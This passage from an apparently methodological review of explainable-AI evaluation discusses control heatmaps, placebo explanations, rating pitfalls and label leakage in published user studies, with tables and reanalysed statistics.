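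Another reason for caution is that the heatmaps prevented mistakes in a bin where the classifier was right with high confidence, so people only had to agree with it. Any picture that looks like supporting evidence could make them more willing to agree. On the medium and hard pictures, where help would have been more useful, the heatmaps had no consistent effect. For example, people who saw only the confidence score caught 43.2% of the wrong labels that the classifier had given with high confidence, compared with 40.2% with Grad-CAM, 37.4% with Extremal Perturbation, and 43.8% with the salient-object map.

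Nguyen and colleagues also compared people with a rule that accepts the classifier's label whenever its confidence score reaches a threshold. With the best threshold, the rule was right 80.79% of the time on ImageNet and 81.14% on dogs. They conclude that on ImageNet, people and the classifier together do better than the classifier alone, and that about half of this improvement occurred without heatmaps.

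But they tested the rule on all the pictures, whereas the six bins leave out those with a confidence between 30% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. The rule does better on the bins alone, weighted in the same way. With a threshold of 60%, it gets every easy picture right and rejects all the wrong labels of medium confidence, for a total of 84.5%, almost the same as the 84.79% that people reached with the confidence score. The heatmap groups still scored 2.4 to 4.2 points higher than the rule. On dogs, a threshold of 40% gives 84.6%, more than any group of people achieved.

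A rule of this kind is trivial to compute and is a useful baseline alongside the control heatmap. If people with heatmaps don't outperform the rule, the study has not shown that the task requires either heatmaps or people.

### Why the control beat a real heatmap on dogs

On the dog test pictures, the salient-object group scored 61.67% and the Extremal Perturbation group 56.67%. The paper reports that this difference and the one between Extremal Perturbation and the confidence score alone are both significant (p < 0.024, rank-based test). A t-test calculated from the published averages and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.07 for either comparison, so the evidence is weaker than "significant" suggests.

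If the difference is real, people may have scored higher because they got better at telling right labels from wrong ones, or because they rejected more labels. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any of the five groups. The attention checks would have caught such a person, but not someone who was only more inclined to reject labels. The table separates the two effects, using the unaltered dog pictures.

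| What people saw | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 16.8 points |
| Grad-CAM | 77.8% | 60.5% | 17.3 points |
| Extremal Perturbation | 79.0% | 67.5% | 11.5 points |
| Salient-object map | 71.2% | 53.8% | 17.4 points |
| Three nearest pictures | 79.6% | 67.0% | 12.6 points |

People with the salient-object map, the control, were more suspicious than any other group, but no better at telling correct dog-breed labels from wrong ones than people who saw only the confidence score. People with Extremal Perturbation maps accepted more labels than people with either of the other heatmaps, including two-thirds of the wrong ones. The control scored higher than Extremal Perturbation, which made people too trusting on a test where trusting the labels lowered their scores.

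The researchers explain the difference by what the maps highlighted. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often highlighted the dog's face, which looks like a sensible reason for naming a breed whether or not the name is right. PoolNet highlighted the whole body and sometimes an irrelevant area. The researchers suspect that people took PoolNet's maps as a sign that the classifier was unreliable. If so, participants scored higher with PoolNet because they judged the classifier by the plausibility of a map that did not depend on it.

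On the normal mix of dog pictures, the classifier is right about four times out of five, so being suspicious of its labels lowers people's accuracy. The salient-object group comes last on this mix, with 75.05%, a point behind Extremal Perturbation. Whether the control beats the real heatmap therefore depends on how many wrong labels the tester includes. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy on right and wrong labels separately, as the appendix does.

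### What the nearest pictures add

The three nearest training pictures did better than any heatmap on the ImageNet test pictures, and significantly better than Grad-CAM and the salient-object map (p < 0.035). In one example, the classifier had called a bee-eater a lorikeet. The nearest lorikeets all had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so people could see that the label was wrong. A heatmap over the bee-eater does not show what a lorikeet looks like.

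The researchers selected the nearest pictures using the classifier's own internal features, so this result doesn't count as a success for an explanation that ignores the model. Before every question, participants in all groups read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random training pictures of it. The nearest-picture group got more relevant pictures and could also look at them while answering, so it is unclear how much the classifier's features contributed. A study could test which difference mattered by keeping the random pictures on the screen for one group and showing another group the nearest pictures according to an unrelated network.

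Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision also did the ImageNet task. The six who saw nearest pictures averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.00%. Laypeople with Grad-CAM averaged 72.58%, so familiarity with attribution methods evidently did not make the heatmaps much more useful. Eleven people are too few to support a more detailed conclusion. None of the researchers saw the salient-object map or the confidence score alone.

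On dogs, the nearest pictures failed in the same way as Extremal Perturbation. The wrong label was usually a similar breed, such as malamute for an Eskimo dog, so three pictures of malamutes seemed to confirm it.

### Strategies that need no explanation

A tester can find out how well one can do without knowing the model by showing people a control heatmap, or by writing down a simple strategy and calculating how often it gives the right answer. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) did both.

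They studied feature visualisations rather than attributions. A feature visualisation is a picture that a program generates to make one unit inside a network respond as strongly as possible. It is meant to show people what the unit responds to, such as a dog's eye or a yellow and black pattern. The researchers reasoned that someone who knows what a unit responds to should be able to predict how its response changes when part of a picture is hidden.

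1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of the network Inception V1.
2. They made two copies and covered part of each with a plain square, 40% as wide as the picture. In one copy the square sat where it reduced the unit's response the most, in the other where it reduced it the least.
3. Participants looked at nine reference images for the unit and chose the copy that they thought would still activate it more strongly.

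Guessing would be right half the time. There were five groups of 50 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. As references, one group saw feature visualisations, one saw other photographs that activated the unit, one saw a mixture, and one saw photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most to the unit. The last group saw no references.

| Who or what made the choice | Correct |
|---|---|
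| People without references | 60% |
| People with feature visualisations | 67% |
| People with any of the other references | 66% to 67% |
| Strategy: keep the main object uncovered | 63% |
| The same strategy, by majority vote of three judges | 70% |
| Strategy: cover the area where the pixels vary least | 63% |

Every kind of reference image helped a little, but synthetic images helped no more than ordinary photographs. The group shown blurred photographs is the most relevant to feature attribution, because its references marked the important region of each example. That group did no better than the groups that had to find the region themselves.

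People without references still beat guessing by 10 points. Units in a network trained to recognise objects tend to respond to objects, so anyone who assumes that a covered dog matters more than covered grass will often be right. The object strategy applies this assumption to every picture by choosing the copy that hides less of the main object. Three of the researchers followed it by eye, and individually they were right 63% of the time on average. That is 3 points better than people without references, which would account for almost half of the 7 points that the feature visualisations added.

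Combining the judges by majority vote raises the figure to 70%, slightly above what people achieved with any references. The researchers treated 58 of the 180 test pictures as coin tosses because they had no clear main object, so the vote must have been right on about 80% of the other 122. Someone could therefore do very well on most of this test without knowing anything about what the unit responds to.

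Zimmermann and colleagues also tried a saliency strategy, which uses a model of human eye movements to choose the copy whose square covers the part people are less likely to look at. It scored lower than the object and variance strategies, but it agreed with people most among the simple strategies whose choices the researchers compared with people's picture by picture. This suggests that participants also relied partly on what caught their eye and made some of the same mistakes.

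Participants saw none of these strategies, so the experiment did not measure how well people would do with a salient-object map. They might apply the object strategy more consistently and gain a few points. Still, a tester can calculate such scores in a few hours from the test pictures alone, before recruiting anyone. If a simple strategy already scores as high as people are likely to with a good explanation, the pictures need changing.

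### Showing predictions instead of explaining them

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested an output-only explanation in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* They point out that users found the bias in Twitter's image cropping by looking at what it did to pictures, without any explanation method. The researchers wanted to know whether modern methods help people find biases better than looking at the outputs does.

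For the test, the researchers wrote Two4Two, a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal out of eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has it moved outwards. When the legs are in between, the two are hard to tell apart. In those cases, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so that using the colour would help a network tell them apart. When the leg position was clear, they made Stretchies' blocks rounder and Peekies' blocks more cubic. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

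The program can change one feature without changing anything else, so the researchers could measure how much their trained network relied on each feature. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions. Changing the colour flipped 7.1% and changing the shape 3.9%, mostly in the direction expected from the bias. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, in no consistent direction.

The researchers compared three kinds of explanation, each with about 50 pictures:

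- **Image grid.** Random pictures in five columns, from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies. This uses only inputs and outputs.
- **Counterfactuals.** Rows in which one animal changes gradually so that the network's score moves from one class to the other.
- **Concepts.** Rows of pictures with highlighted regions that activate the same pattern inside the network.

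The researchers first ran a study with 50 people to check that the grid did not make the task too easy. Only 49% of those whose answers counted judged the colour correctly, so a better explanation could still raise the score. The main study had 240 participants, and 192 remained after the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the task. Participants judged whether each of five features was relevant to the network. The table gives the share of correct answers.

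| Feature | Relevant to the network | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour of the animal | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Participants shown the grid did far better than those shown the concepts (p < 0.001), and their scores did not differ significantly from those of participants shown the counterfactuals (p = 0.44). The concept group got only about a third of the answers right, which is worse than guessing. Many of them expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. Instead, they saw the whole animal highlighted, sometimes with background, which could mean that the network used the colour, the shape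 or the legs.

Attribution maps have the same limitation, since colour and shape occupy the same pixels. But Sixt and colleagues did not test an attribution map, and they designed the animals partly to be difficult for saliency methods. The concepts may also have been poor, since even the five the researchers selected correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). The result is a reason for caution about highlighted regions in general, but it does not show how well Grad-CAM would do.

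The grid and the counterfactuals tied overall, but they differed on individual features in ways that matter in practice. Counterfactuals were better than the grid at revealing the role of the legs and the colour, the two features the network relied on most, and worse for the background. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, but all three remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The background changed very slightly along the rows of counterfactuals, and some participants noticed this and thought the background was relevant.

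Whether that was a mistake is debatable. Changing the background shifted the network's score by 0.52 in a typical case, almost as much as changing the shape (0.58). The background counts as irrelevant only because changing it raised the score in some cases and lowered it in others. Without the background question, the counterfactuals would lead the grid by almost 9 points instead of 4. Testers who score people against a list of relevant features should check how the result changes without the borderline features.

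The exclusions may also have distorted the comparison. Two annotators read participants' written reasons and excluded people who had copied their answers or gravely misunderstood the instructions. They removed 9 of the 80 people in the grid group, 18 in the counterfactual group and 21 in the concept group. If the explanations caused some of the confusion, removing confused people made the counterfactuals and concepts look better relative to the grid than they were.

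If a method does worse than the grid, people would have learned more from looking at the model's predictions. The method may still be informative, since the grid also contains information about the model. Sixt and colleagues estimate that testing one new method against the grid would cost about £1,400.

### When real maps do better than the control

Müller's review accepted several kinds of comparison, including no explanation, bottom-up image saliency and random guessing. A map can beat one of these and lose to another. Beating random guessing is the least informative result, because even a map that ignores the model can do it.

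Experiments with model-independent maps suggest that attribution maps are more useful than these controls when the two highlight different regions. On the huskies, the classifier relied on the background, the control did not reveal this, and Grad-CAM was far more useful. In Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet photographs, the heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong, and PoolNet, which ignores the classifier, marks the main object too. People are unlikely to draw different conclusions about the classifier from two maps that highlight the same object, even if only one was computed from it.

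Another analysis by Nguyen and colleagues is consistent with this. They used three standard measures to score how well each Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation map matched the box an annotator had drawn around the object. If heatmaps were useful because they covered the object, people should have been more accurate on images whose maps fit the box well. The correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was at most 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and close to zero in every other case. A plain box around the object would get a perfect score on such measures, but there is little reason to expect it to help people judge whether a label is correct.

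The difference in tasks also matters. Colin and colleagues asked people to predict the classifier's output, and knowing what the classifier relies on directly helps with that. Nguyen and colleagues asked people whether a label was correct, which those who recognise the object can answer without thinking about the classifier. No experiment described here has used the same task with both kinds of picture, so the evidence cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the pictures.

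Newer experiments have not settled this. Geng and colleagues (2025) included a control but used the same task as Colin and colleagues. Baer and colleagues (2026) had no group whose heatmaps ignored the classifier, so their results cannot show how well people would have performed without any information about the classifier.

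## Placebo explanations and what ratings miss

Edge detectors and salient-object maps work only for images. For text, tables and written justifications, the usual control is a placebo explanation, which has the form of a real explanation but carries no information about the decision it accompanies.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of placebo explanations to an experiment in which Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked 120 people at a library copying machine to let them go first. When the researcher wanted only five copies, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. If the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses a copying machine, 93% agreed.

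### Three kinds of placebo

| Placebo | How to make it | What comparing with it removes | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random highlights or scores | Mark as many words as the real explanation does, or draw a random score for each column | The effect of seeing highlights or bars at all | The choice of words or columns |
| An explanation from another case | Shuffle the real explanations so that no case keeps its own | The effect of style, and of anything that holds for every case | What the explanation says about this case |
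| A sentence that restates the decision | Write a "because" clause that adds nothing to what people already know | The effect of being given a reason | All the information in the real explanation, including general facts about the subject |

For the bank's loan applicant, a restating sentence could be "We approved this loan because the score was high enough." A swapped explanation might list "no debts" as a strength, although the form next to it shows two debts. As with shuffled heatmaps, it is safer to swap only between similar cases, such as applicants with the same outcome. An ordinary shuffle leaves one explanation with its original case on average, however many cases there are, so the tester has to reshuffle until every explanation is with a different case.

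In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) count only true but empty statements as placebos, and consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. Their objection is reasonable, because random highlights presented as the model's important words are false and could mislead people. A real explanation that beats a harmful placebo may still be no better than no explanation, so a study with a placebo also needs a no-explanation condition.

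### Random highlights on hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help, participants were right 51.1% of the time, while a linear classifier was right about 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 Amazon Mechanical Turk participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

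The real explanation coloured the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier, using darker blue for larger weights. The placebo coloured ten random words. Both groups also saw the classifier's prediction.

Participants followed the classifier's prediction 78.7% of the time with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones (p < 0.001). They also followed it significantly more often with random highlights than when they saw the prediction alone. Lai and Tan conclude that the real highlights gave people valuable information beyond a placebo effect.

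The published figures allow a closer look at this conclusion. A participant is right after following a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one. If $f$ is the share of all predictions that people follow and $w$ is the share of wrong predictions that they follow, then

$$\text{accuracy} = f + 0.13\,(1 - 2w)$$

With real highlights, accuracy was 72.5%, so people must have followed about 74% of the wrong predictions and 79% of the right ones. The highlights made people more likely to follow the predictions, but not much better at spotting mistakes.

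For random highlights, the formula gives a lower limit on accuracy. In every group, people followed wrong predictions less often than right ones, so $w$ was at most 73.4% and accuracy was at least 67%. People who saw only the prediction were right 61.9% of the time. Random highlights therefore raised accuracy by at least 5 percentage points, compared with roughly 11 for the real highlights.

This gain depended on the classifier being far better than the participants. Anything that persuades people to follow such a classifier will raise their accuracy, but the same persuasion would lower it if the classifier were poor. Participants followed the classifier more even when they were falsely told it was right only 50% of the time than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when the researchers added that this meant 5 out of 10 times.

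Lai and Tan also tested highlights without showing the prediction, and people who saw them were slightly more accurate than people without help. They did not test random highlights in that condition, so the small gain can't be compared with a placebo.

### Random scores for rental prices

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo explanation for tabular data. Their 796 participants saw explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right answer.

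Each participant made ten such choices and saw only one kind of explanation, always as a bar chart of the most important columns. The real explanations were SHAP values or the coefficients of ridge or lasso linear models. For the placebo, the researchers drew random importance scores. The "sparse" data had eight more columns than the "dense" data, most of them for categories.

| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
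|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |

Someone with no information should be right half the time, but people shown random scores were right 60.2% of the time on sparse data. The researchers suspect that these participants chose the model with the smaller displayed error, although they were told not to rely on it. That strategy is right in 5 of 10 cases on dense data and 6 of 10 on sparse data, which almost exactly matches the placebo groups' accuracy.

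On sparse data, SHAP's lead is 19.5 points over guessing and 9.3 points over the placebo. Each cell contains about 1,000 answers, but they are not independent, because they concern the same ten cases, which differed greatly in difficulty. If they were independent, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 points. SHAP probably did help on sparse data, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

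Ridge explanations did 13.5 points worse than the placebo on sparse data. That may not mean they did harm, because the ridge and lasso explanations each described their own model, so those participants may have seen different errors. The experiment challenges the assumption that any explanation is better than none, but it can't test this directly because it had no group without explanations.

### Empty sentences in a diet app

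Eiband and colleagues tested written justifications on 30 people in three groups of ten. Participants used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another read placebos such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The third read that the algorithm used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and saw the certainty of each recommendation.

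Nobody in the no-explanation group chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups. Both groups with explanations also had higher median answers to all but one of the questions about trust.

Ten people per group are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers report no significance tests. Fisher's exact test comparing zero salads with four gives p ≈ 0.09. The tie between placebo and real explanations is even less informative, since it is compatible with a true difference of 40 percentage points in either direction.

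The placebo also had some content, a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have been responding to that promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

Other experiments suggest that an uninformative explanation can also lower people's trust in an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs were winners. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than without any. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.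 In a study by Bingjie Liu that Shymanski and colleagues describe, placebo explanations increased trust only when people thought they came from a human.

A tester therefore can't predict the size, or even the direction, of the placebo effect from earlier studies and has to measure it each time.

### Swapped explanations read by language models

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) swapped written explanations between cases. They used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as participants instead of people.

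The task used a program that predicted a household's weekly electricity use. For each of 60 weeks, the language models received the program's inputs, prediction, SHAP values and average error, and judged whether the prediction was off by less than 5%, 5 to 15%, 15 to 30%, or more than 30%. In one condition, they also received a short text about the prediction that GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 had written from the SHAP values. In another, the text described a different week.

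| Written explanation | Answers | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| Real | 240 | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| From another week | 240 | 0.458 | 3.90 |

The three accuracies did not differ significantly. Real texts raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), and the increase from swapped texts fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between real and swapped texts.

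The researchers conclude that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever the text says. The test was too weak to show much about accuracy. The prediction was off by 5 to 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a participant who always gave that answer would score 0.483, higher than the score in any of the three conditions. The results also varied between experiments. Another experiment gave the same models the same task and information, and they scored 0.392 with the real texts and 0.417 without them.

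All three conditions included the SHAP values, so the swap tested only what the prose added to them. The other experiment also compared SHAP values with no explanation. Accuracy rose from 0.358 with no explanation to 0.383 with SHAP values, but the difference was not significant.

The one clear effect the texts had on accuracy was harmful. When the researchers fed the electricity program unrealistic inputs, the language models identified 30% of its predictions as unreliable without texts and only 15% with them. That experiment had no swapped texts, so the harm could have come from the texts' content or from the presence of any text.

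Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more easily reassured by fluent writing, but say only studies with people can confirm this.

### When ratings and performance disagree

A placebo explanation can raise people's performance without informing them, and it can also earn good ratings. Shymanski and colleagues measured both effects in one experiment. Their 189 participants learned to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should claim their Social Security pension to get the most money. They practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each. One group saw only the answers. A second group also read placebos such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third also read "actionable explanations", which give the underlying rule, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments.

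Everyone then took a test of ten new scenarios without explanations, and rated the experience on a 7-point scale.

| Group | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | 3.05 years |
| Actionable | 2.52 years |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but its errors were not significantly smaller than those of the no-explanation group (p = 0.073). The actionable group also earned larger bonuses for accuracy than either of those groups.

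Yet people were equally satisfied with the program whether its explanations were placebos or actionable. The researchers tested this equivalence directly, with a margin of half a point. Compared with no explanations, placebos neither helped people nor made them more satisfied with the practice session.

The result depends on which question people were asked. Satisfaction with the program combined ratings of three statements, two of which were about enjoyment. Three other statements were about whether the explanations had helped people understand the scenarios, and the actionable group rated these about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the placebo group did. The difference was not significant (p = 0.091), but the study had 63 people per group, and it would take about 175 per group to detect a difference of that size reliably. The gap in test errors was about 0.6 standard deviations. Ratings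 of helpfulness may therefore reflect a real difference, but less clearly than a test does.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that people preferred the explanation that was worse at revealing mistakes. Participants decided whether a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat, with advice from a simulated AI. One kind of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, much like a feature attribution without scores.

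| Measure, among the 65 people who saw both kinds | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The difference on wrong advice was significant (p = 0.01), but the one on right advice was not. If the AI is right three times out of four, these figures give overall accuracies of about 74% and 73%. The preferred explanation was hardly worse overall, so anyone who looked only at total accuracy would have missed the problem. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

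Preferences also changed with the task. When another 183 people had to predict the AI's answer, they were equally accurate with both kinds of explanation, but 62% preferred the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, so they favour the easier one. People who only want to answer the question about the food can trust the AI and skip an explanation that takes effort.

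Neither study tested attribution maps, but the evidence on maps is consistent with their findings. In the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, people's confidence did not indicate how accurate they were, and whenever one of the two attribution methods led them to the right conclusion, the other did not. Müller concludes that usefulness can't be reliably inferred from ratings.

### Collecting ratings that mean something

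The usual defence of ratings is that nobody benefits from a tool they refuse to use. In most experiments people have to look at the explanation, while at work they can ignore it or switch it off. Buçinca and colleagues criticise ratings, but they also say that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI and its explanations, and they want researchers to report ratings alongside performance. This seems right, as long as researchers treat ratings as evidence of acceptance and not of usefulness.

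A rating is much easier to interpret if other participants rate a placebo on the same scale without knowing that it is one. In Hase and Bansal's study, LIME received an average rating of 4.78 for film reviews, which would mean little if random highlights had received 4.7. A rating of 2.5 for random highlights would clearly show that people saw a difference, but it would still be evidence only that LIME's choice of words was plausible.

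Participants should read the same description for both kinds of explanation and learn about the placebo only after the study. Each person can rate one kind of explanation, or both in random order. Comparing separate groups takes many people because ratings vary widely. With a standard deviation of 1.7, as in Hase and Bansal's data, detecting a difference of half a point requires about 180 people per group if each gives one rating.

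Researchers who report favourable ratings on several questions may have measured the same general impression each time. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people judge explanations that show how a case would have to change to get a different prediction. Participants answered five questions, about accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. A single factor accounted for 74.1% of the variation in their answers. Answers about accuracy followed the same pattern as the others, even though that question was about the model's prediction and not the explanation.

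Individual raters also agreed very little with each other. To rank single explanations, a tester has to average over many people. If the ratings of two people correlate at $r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ people is

$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r$ = 0.05, even 24 raters per explanation, about as many as Liedeker and colleagues had, give a reliability of only 0.56.

The timing of ratings matters too. Shymanski and colleagues collected theirs after the test, in which people saw their error after every answer. People with lower test error tended to give higher ratings to the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 with test error) and to the explanations' help (−0.32). Good explanations could have improved both performance and ratings, but people may also have rated the explanations higher because they had just done well. Collecting ratings before people see any scores avoids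 this problem.

People's reports that an explanation influenced them are also unreliable evidence that it was useful. In Lai and Tan's experiment, participants who reported that the hints had influenced their decisions were significantly more accurate than those who did not, even in the group shown random highlights. The hints included the classifier's prediction, so these participants had probably just followed it more often.

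A tester who wants to know whether people will use an explanation can also hide it behind a button and count how often they open it. The placebo needs the same button. People will open both at first out of curiosity, so the tester should compare the counts from later trials.

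## Explanations that give away the answer

Unlike placebos, some explanations reveal the model's decision, but they reveal nothing else. Researchers call this label leakage, and it can produce a perfect score in forward simulation.

### A heatmap that works as a code

Suppose a classifier labels pictures as huskies or wolves, and a tester has picked the pictures so that half of the classifier's predictions are wrong. A short program reads each prediction and paints a red patch on the picture, in the left corner for "husky" and in the right corner for "wolf".

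| Animal in the picture | Classifier's prediction | Red patch |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | Husky | Left |
| Husky | Wolf | Right |
| Wolf | Wolf | Right |
| Wolf | Husky | Left |

A participant who judges by the animal predicts two of these four outputs correctly. One who has worked out the code, which takes only a few labelled examples, predicts all four and would be just as accurate on thousands more. The second participant still doesn't know how the classifier tells the animals apart, and their accuracy would fall back to about 50% without the patches.

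The program uses the classifier's output but not its weights, gradients or activations, so the heatmap is an output-only explanation. It would look the same for any two classifiers that give the same outputs on these pictures, even if one relied on the snow and the other on the ears. The heatmap already scores 100%, so no real attribution map can beat it.

Other codes are much harder to spot. Ten cells of a Grad-CAM map, each either on or off, have 1,024 combinations, enough to give each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes its own. A person would probably never notice the pattern, but a neural network in the participant's place could learn to decode it.

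Faithful explanations also give away the model's answer. The loan applicant's contributions, measured from the average applicant, are +2, −3 and −1, which add up to −2. Anyone who knows that the average applicant scores 8 can work out that this one scores 6 and gets the loan. Integrated Gradients and SHAP attributions are designed to add up this way. Such leaks make a high score in forward simulation hard to interpret, but they don't show that the explanation is bad.

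This problem arises only when participants have to predict a model's output while looking at the explanation for it. If they are judging whether a prediction is right, they can already see the prediction, so the explanation can't give it away.

### Withholding explanations during the test

The simplest remedy is to show explanations only during training, as Colin and colleagues did. The corner patches are then useless, because every training picture already comes with the model's prediction.

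Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used the same design with neural networks in place of people. A "teacher" network classified film reviews as positive or negative and was right 93.5% of the time. A "student" network learned to reproduce the teacher's predictions from examples. Some students also received highlights covering the 10% of words that an attribution method had ranked highest in each training review. No student saw highlights during the test. The value of the explanations is

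$$A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

where $A$ is the share of new reviews on which student and teacher agree, for students trained with and without highlights.

The researchers tried two ways of making students use the highlights. Attention regularisation penalises a student if its attention weights, which control how much it uses each word, do not match the highlights. In multitask learning, the student has to predict both the teacher's label and which words are highlighted.

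The researchers first used highlights made by people, to check that students could learn from good highlights at all. With 600 training reviews and attention regularisation, these highlights raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%.

The main experiment included random highlights and a position code as controls. The code highlighted the first 10% of the words if the teacher's prediction was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. The table gives three of the 14 combinations of student, learning method and number of reviews. The LSTM, an older type of network than BERT, has no attention weights here.

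| Highlighted words | BERT, attention regularisation, 1,000 reviews | BERT, multitask, 4,000 reviews | LSTM, multitask, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 93.6% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| Position code | 82.8% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 94.0% | 77.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% | 94.5% | 78.8% |
| Teacher's attention weights | 93.9% | 96.0% | 78.1% |

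The position code would have scored 100% if the highlights had been visible during the test. With the highlights hidden, it did worse than no highlights in 11 of the 14 combinations. It clearly hurt students' performance under attention regularisation, because it trained them to concentrate on the opening of each review.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations can't beat the no-explanation control, but in the LSTM column the position code beat it by 6.3 points and random highlights by 4.7. Predicting highlighted words may have helped this student whatever the words were, or the LSTM without highlights may have trained badly. Either way, the teacher's attention weights gained 7 points over the no-explanation control but only 0.7 over the position code. A comparison with trivial explanations is therefore still needed, even though withholding explanations stops the leak.

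The ranking of attribution methods also depended on the student. Across pairs of student types and learning methods, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.52. Even in this design, an "explanation" that listed all of the teacher's weights would let a student copy the teacher exactly, so the researchers allowed only formats that people can read.

They then tried the design on 30 crowdworkers. Each person read 40 reviews with highlights, then predicted the teacher's output on 20 reviews without them. Half of the teacher's predictions were wrong. Accuracy was 68% after training with LIME, 69% with attention weights and 75% with random highlights, and none of the differences was significant. With about ten people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. It also had no group that trained without highlights.

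### Adjusting the score for leaks

Testers have to keep the explanation visible if they want to measure whether it helps people with the case it explains. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed correcting the score in such tests for answers the explanation gives away. They studied explanations written as sentences, but the method also works for heatmaps.

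An observer predicts each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, the case counts as leaking. Let $a_i$, $k_i$ and $b_i$ be 1 if the observer gets case $i$ right in the first, second and third attempt, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score is

$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0}(b_i-a_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1}(b_i-a_i)\right)$$

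where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of non-leaking and leaking cases. Each group gets half the weight, however many cases it has.

Here is an invented example with ten cases:

| Number of cases | Right from the explanation alone | Right from the input alone | Right from both | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | +1 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | No | No | Yes | +1 |
| 1 | No | Yes | No | −1 |
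| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |

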